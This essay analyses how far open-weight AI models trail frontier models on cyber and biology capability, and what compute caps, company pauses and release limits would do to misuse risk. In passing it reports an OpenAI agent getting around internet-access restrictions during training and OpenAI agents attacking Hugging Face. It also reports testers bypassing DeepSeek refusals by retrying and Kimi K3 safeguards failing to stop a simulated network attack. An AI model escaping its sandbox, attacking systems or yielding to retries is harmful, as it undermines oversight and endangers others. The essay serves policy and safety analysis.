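Leading open-weight models lag closed ones by four to seven months on cyber tasks, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 analysis by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). GLM-5.2, the stronger of the two Chinese models it covers, matched closed models from four months earlier on short tasks that test a single skill. On a simulated attack against a company network, it got only as far as a model almost seven months older. Through most of 2025, AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months.

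Moonshot's Kimi K3 followed in July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, reports that of the 32 steps in the same simulated attack, GLM-5.2 completed 11 on average, Kimi K3 completed 17 and the best American models completed 28.5. Kimi K3 finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The simulated network had no active defenders, so this is weak evidence about well-protected companies. But Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack, and Moonshot has since published its weights, according to TechInformed.

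It is hard to tell whether the gap is closing. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* places the newer GLM-5.3 at the upper end of AISI's range. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggests that the general lag could grow to about nine months, because the United States has tightened its rules on renting advanced chips to Chinese companies and American developers have made their models harder to copy.

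A delay model could reasonably assume a lag of three to nine months, but these figures cover general ability and cyber skill, and AISI warns against applying its result to other fields. Anthropic assessed Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026. If biology followed the same pattern, anyone could download a model as helpful with biology by about March 2027. That model would probably have weaker safeguards too, since CAISI found that GLM-5.2 blocks fewer sensitive biology questions than American models.

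Defenders can use the lag between frontier and open-weight models to prepare. In early December 2026, the US National Security Agency announced that leading AI companies had reported discoveries affecting the security of some encryption now in use (Associated Press, *Tech Companies Back U.S. Call to Upgrade Encryption Systems*, 2026). If open-weight models can repeat those discoveries in three to nine months, organisations have about that long to upgrade. Upgrading won't protect data that adversaries have already copied, and the agency believes they are storing such data to decrypt later.

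### Whether followers depend on the leaders

A frontier pause slows open-weight developers only if they depend on the companies that pause. They might depend on them for distillation, for example, which is training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. In late July 2026, the White House stepped up its accusations that Chinese companies were doing this without permission, according to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*. Several of the companies deny it.

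The Decoder suggests that distillation may help explain why Kimi K3 trails American models by so much on cyber exploits. That would make sense if safeguards kept the American models from producing the answers a copier needed. If this explanation is right, a pause would deprive followers of new material, but only after they had finished copying what existing models provide.

GLM-5.3 seems to be evidence for the opposite view. Its developer, Z.ai, used the same base model as for GLM-5.2 and attributed every gain to post-training, according to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026). Post-training is further training after pretraining, the large initial run that produces the base model. A halt to large pretraining runs would therefore not have affected GLM-5.3. But Z.ai's statement doesn't establish where the post-training examples came from. If some were outputs of American models, GLM-5.3 still depended on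 the frontier.

Followers can also learn from published research, or from seeing that something is possible. A long pause at the frontier would probably slow them without stopping them. Restrictions on chips affect them more directly, whatever the leaders do.

### How soon a capability falls below a compute limit

Governments could cap the computation, or compute, that developers may use to train a model. But better methods keep reducing the compute needed for a given capability. Estimates of this reduction range from about threefold to about sixtyfold a year, partly because researchers disagree about whether to count better data and post-training.

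Epoch AI's figures support at least the lower end. OpenAI used about 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-4, which it released in March 2023. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 3.3 × 10²⁴ to train DeepSeek-V3, which came out in December 2024 and scored seven points higher. That is a sixfold reduction in under two years, or about 2.8-fold a year. The reduction would be larger for a model that only matched GPT-4's score. But two models from different companies can differ in efficiency for reasons other than progress over time.

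If a capability first requires C operations, the legal limit is L, and the compute needed falls by a factor of g each year, the capability comes within the limit after:

t = ln(C/L)/ln(g)

Suppose the first model that can give attackers some dangerous kind of help takes 10²⁶ operations to train, and governments cap training at 10²⁵. If the compute needed to reach the same capability falls threefold each year, a developer could legally train an equally capable model after 2.1 years. If it falls sixtyfold each year, a developer could do so after about seven months.

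Epoch AI estimates, speculatively, that training GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations. Less than six months after GPT-5's release, Moonshot released the open-weight Kimi K2.5, which took about 5.8 × 10²⁴. It scored 148.2 to GPT-5's 150.0, a difference well within the margin of error. A cap of 10²⁵ operations would have banned GPT-5 and allowed Kimi K2.5. The comparison probably overstates the pace of progress, because OpenAI may not have trained GPT-5 with as little compute as it could, and Moonshot may have benefited from copying. A cap on the largest runs would make copying harder, since there would be fewer advanced models to copy.

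To keep a capability out of reach, governments would have to keep lowering the cap, and each reduction would affect more developers whose models pose little danger.

### Biological design tools

Biological design tools are AI models trained mainly on DNA or protein data to predict or design biological molecules. The largest version of Evo 2, an open biology model, has about 40 billion parameters. Its developers trained it on about 9.3 trillion DNA letters. At the usual estimate of six operations per parameter for each letter, the training took about 2.2 × 10²⁴ operations, or a thirtieth of Epoch's estimate for GPT-5. Many tools that design single proteins need far less computation to train.

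A compute cap aimed at the most advanced chatbots would therefore miss these tools. A 2023 US executive order addressed this with a separate reporting threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, a thousand times lower than its general threshold. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Evo 2, released the following month, was trained with more than 20 times as many operations as the lower threshold.

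Biological design tools help trained biologists more than novices, because the user has to know what to ask for, then make the DNA and test the result. A chatbot that could run the tools and interpret their output would make them useful to more people. A frontier pause could postpone better chatbots of this kind, but people could still combine the chatbots they already have with design tools that keep improving.

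### Getting more from existing models

Attackers can also gain from the falling cost of running a model. AISI estimated that a full attempt at its simulated network attack cost about $85 with either of two Claude models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model performed worse in that simulation. But on short tasks that it and a Claude model from five months earlier always solved, DeepSeek's model cost $0.28 a task and the Claude model cost $12.50. AISI based these figures on advertised prices, so the true costs may differ.

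Low prices matter most for unreliable models. An attacker whose model succeeds one time in ten needs ten attempts on average, which becomes affordable once each attempt costs a dollar or two. Failed attempts might alert real defenders, but an attacker with many possible targets could move on to another. Hardware is still some obstacle, since Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, too many to run on an ordinary computer, and most attackers would have to rent a large system.

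People also learn to use existing models better, and pausing the development of new ones doesn't stop that. The novices in the 2025 laboratory trial still had room to improve. Even AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open models because it didn't tune its tests to get the most from them. When DeepSeek V4-Pro refused a task, the testers got past the refusal by trying again a few times.

### The company pauses of 2026

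OpenAI paused some of its work twice in 2026, both times because of how its own systems behaved rather than because criminals were using them. In August it announced that it had stopped some training of its latest models for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. In September, after an AI agent got around restrictions on its internet access during training, the company paused further training and tool use for its most capable models.

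Rivals carried on. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September.

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had moved pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. He still considered stopping AI development altogether "infeasible and undesirable", according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. But he called for laws to block the training or deployment of models above certain capability levels unless safety and security improved to match.

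Anthropic kept selling its existing models and released new ones on 9 November. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, argues that nobody outside the company can verify the delay, since only Anthropic knows the original date and decides when to resume. The post accepts that Anthropic probably postponed something, because the company also mentioned a delay in its stock-market prospectus, where a false statement would carry legal risk.

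How much such a delay affects attackers depends on how close other developers are behind. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes an essay in which Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. These short leads make the delay a setback for Anthropic, but they also mean a rival could soon release a similar model. The frontier might then be delayed by less than six weeks, or not at all. Meanwhile, Raschka records that Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November and Amazon published Ergo's on 1 December.

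Carlsmith uses the term "burning a lead" for a company slowing down without falling behind, and points out that the time gained is limited to the size of the lead. A company can also drop out of the race, but then whoever remains keeps creating the danger.

Anthropic's use of the six weeks could affect misuse more than the delay itself. One of its two aims for that time is to make its model weights harder to steal. If it succeeds, a state or criminal group may never get an unrestricted copy, whereas a delay only postpones a model's arrival.

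Anthropic's earlier decision to hold back Mythos probably did more to limit uplift. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei said the company kept the model from general release between February and June 2026 and gave up much of a several-month lead. Selected defenders had access for part of that time, but the public, including anyone who wanted to distil the model, did not. The company could limit release in this way without stopping research.

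### What each kind of delay stops

The table assumes that people comply with each measure. The last column lists what an analyst should still include in the background hazard during the delay.

| Kind of delay | Existing uplift | Further uplift it prevents or postpones | Uplift left in the background hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| One company pauses | Unchanged | Help from that company's next models, unless a rival offers the same | Existing uplift and almost all further uplift |
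| All developers halt large training runs | Unchanged | Help from models that need more compute than the cap allows | Existing uplift, more post-training, more efficient small models, design tools and growing skill |
| Developers limit release | Unchanged, unless they also restrict models already on sale | Public use and copying of new frontier models, until someone steals or matches them | Existing public models, independent open-weight progress, design tools and growing skill |
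| Governments limit open weights | Unchanged, because copies already circulate | New models that nobody can recall, in countries that apply the limit | Existing copies, misuse of closed models, releases from other countries and growing skill |
| All developers halt training and algorithmic research | Unchanged | Most help from new models of any size, including design tools if the halt covers them | Existing uplift, cheaper hardware, growing skill and secret research |

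During any of these delays, the developer of a closed model can still reduce existing uplift by strengthening the model's safeguards, banning users or withdrawing the model.

Limits on open weights need broad international support because most of the strongest open models are Chinese. The White House has raised the possibility of banning American companies from using Chinese models, according to @IT, but an attacker could still download them. Within a week, 235 companies had signed an open letter against restricting open models. The US government's voluntary reviews reportedly covered only closed models, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

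Such limits also make defense harder. When OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, the company asked closed models for help, but their safeguards blocked the requests, so it used an open GLM model instead. Giving vetted defenders access to closed models with fewer restrictions could reduce this problem.

The broadest proposal covers research as well as training. Bostrom cites the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares call for a global ban on advanced AI, the computing infrastructure behind it and research into better algorithms. Banning that research would close the largest gap in a compute cap, because the compute needed for a dangerous model would fall more slowly. But a research ban would be much harder to enforce than a compute cap. Carlsmith notes that AI companies depend on large amounts of computing hardware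 from a very specific supply chain, which gives governments some control over training. Governments have no comparable way to control small-scale research.

If algorithms improve while large training runs are paused, progress may also jump when the halt ends, as developers combine years of better methods with unrestricted compute. Carlsmith counts such "overhangs" among the ways restraint can backfire, since society would have had no chance to adapt gradually. Any further help AI gives to misusers that the halt had postponed could then arrive all at once.

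Wider restraint may still be easier to achieve than the behaviour of rival companies suggests. Carlsmith imagines two countries racing to build superintelligence, where the chance of extinction is 50% if one country builds it first, 60% if the other does, and 10% if both go slowly. A country that expects its rival to rush has reason to rush too. But if it expects its rival to hold back, rushing would raise the chance of extinction from 10% to 50%, so it has a strong reason to hold back. The argument fails if one side doesn't believe in the danger. Developers who see open weights as safe and commercially useful may be in that position, and a few of them would be enough to keep misuse capability spreading.

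### When attackers catch up during a pause

If followers mostly copy the leaders, they will have nothing left to copy once they reach the level at which the leaders paused. Even in this favourable case, uplift from open models keeps growing for the first three to nine months, so a six-week pause would end before attackers using those models noticed any difference. A delay model should therefore base the hazard during a long pause on what the best closed models could do for attackers without safeguards, rather than on the weaker models that are public when the pause begins.

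On the less favourable reading, followers keep advancing beyond the point where the leaders paused. In the earlier example where existing models accounted for a quarter of the misuse hazard, the best wait was 19.1 years if the pause kept new models from everyone. If only the leaders pause and open-weight developers add the other three-quarters of the hazard within six months, the best wait falls to 12.3 years, or to 16.3 years if they add only a third of that remainder.

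If followers took five years to catch up instead of six months, the best wait would also fall to 12.3 years. They have caught up by year 12 in either case, and Binder's optimum depends only on the hazard at that point. Slower spread makes the earlier years safer, so it improves the chance of a good outcome without changing the best launch date.

A pause that binds only the leading companies might be one of the pauses that Bostrom warns could backfire. The companies most able to build defenses would stop, while attackers' tools kept improving. Defenders who have early access to the best closed models would also lose that advantage once open models caught up.

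Whether a pause leaves defenders worse off depends on how they use the time. A model at a fixed level of capability can find only a limited number of flaws in existing software, so a long pause would let maintainers fix them. But at the 2026 rate of repair that would take years, and open-weight models may match Mythos long before maintainers finish. Without a pause, defenders would keep a head start of several months with each new model, but each model would find more flaws before maintainers had fixed the last batch.
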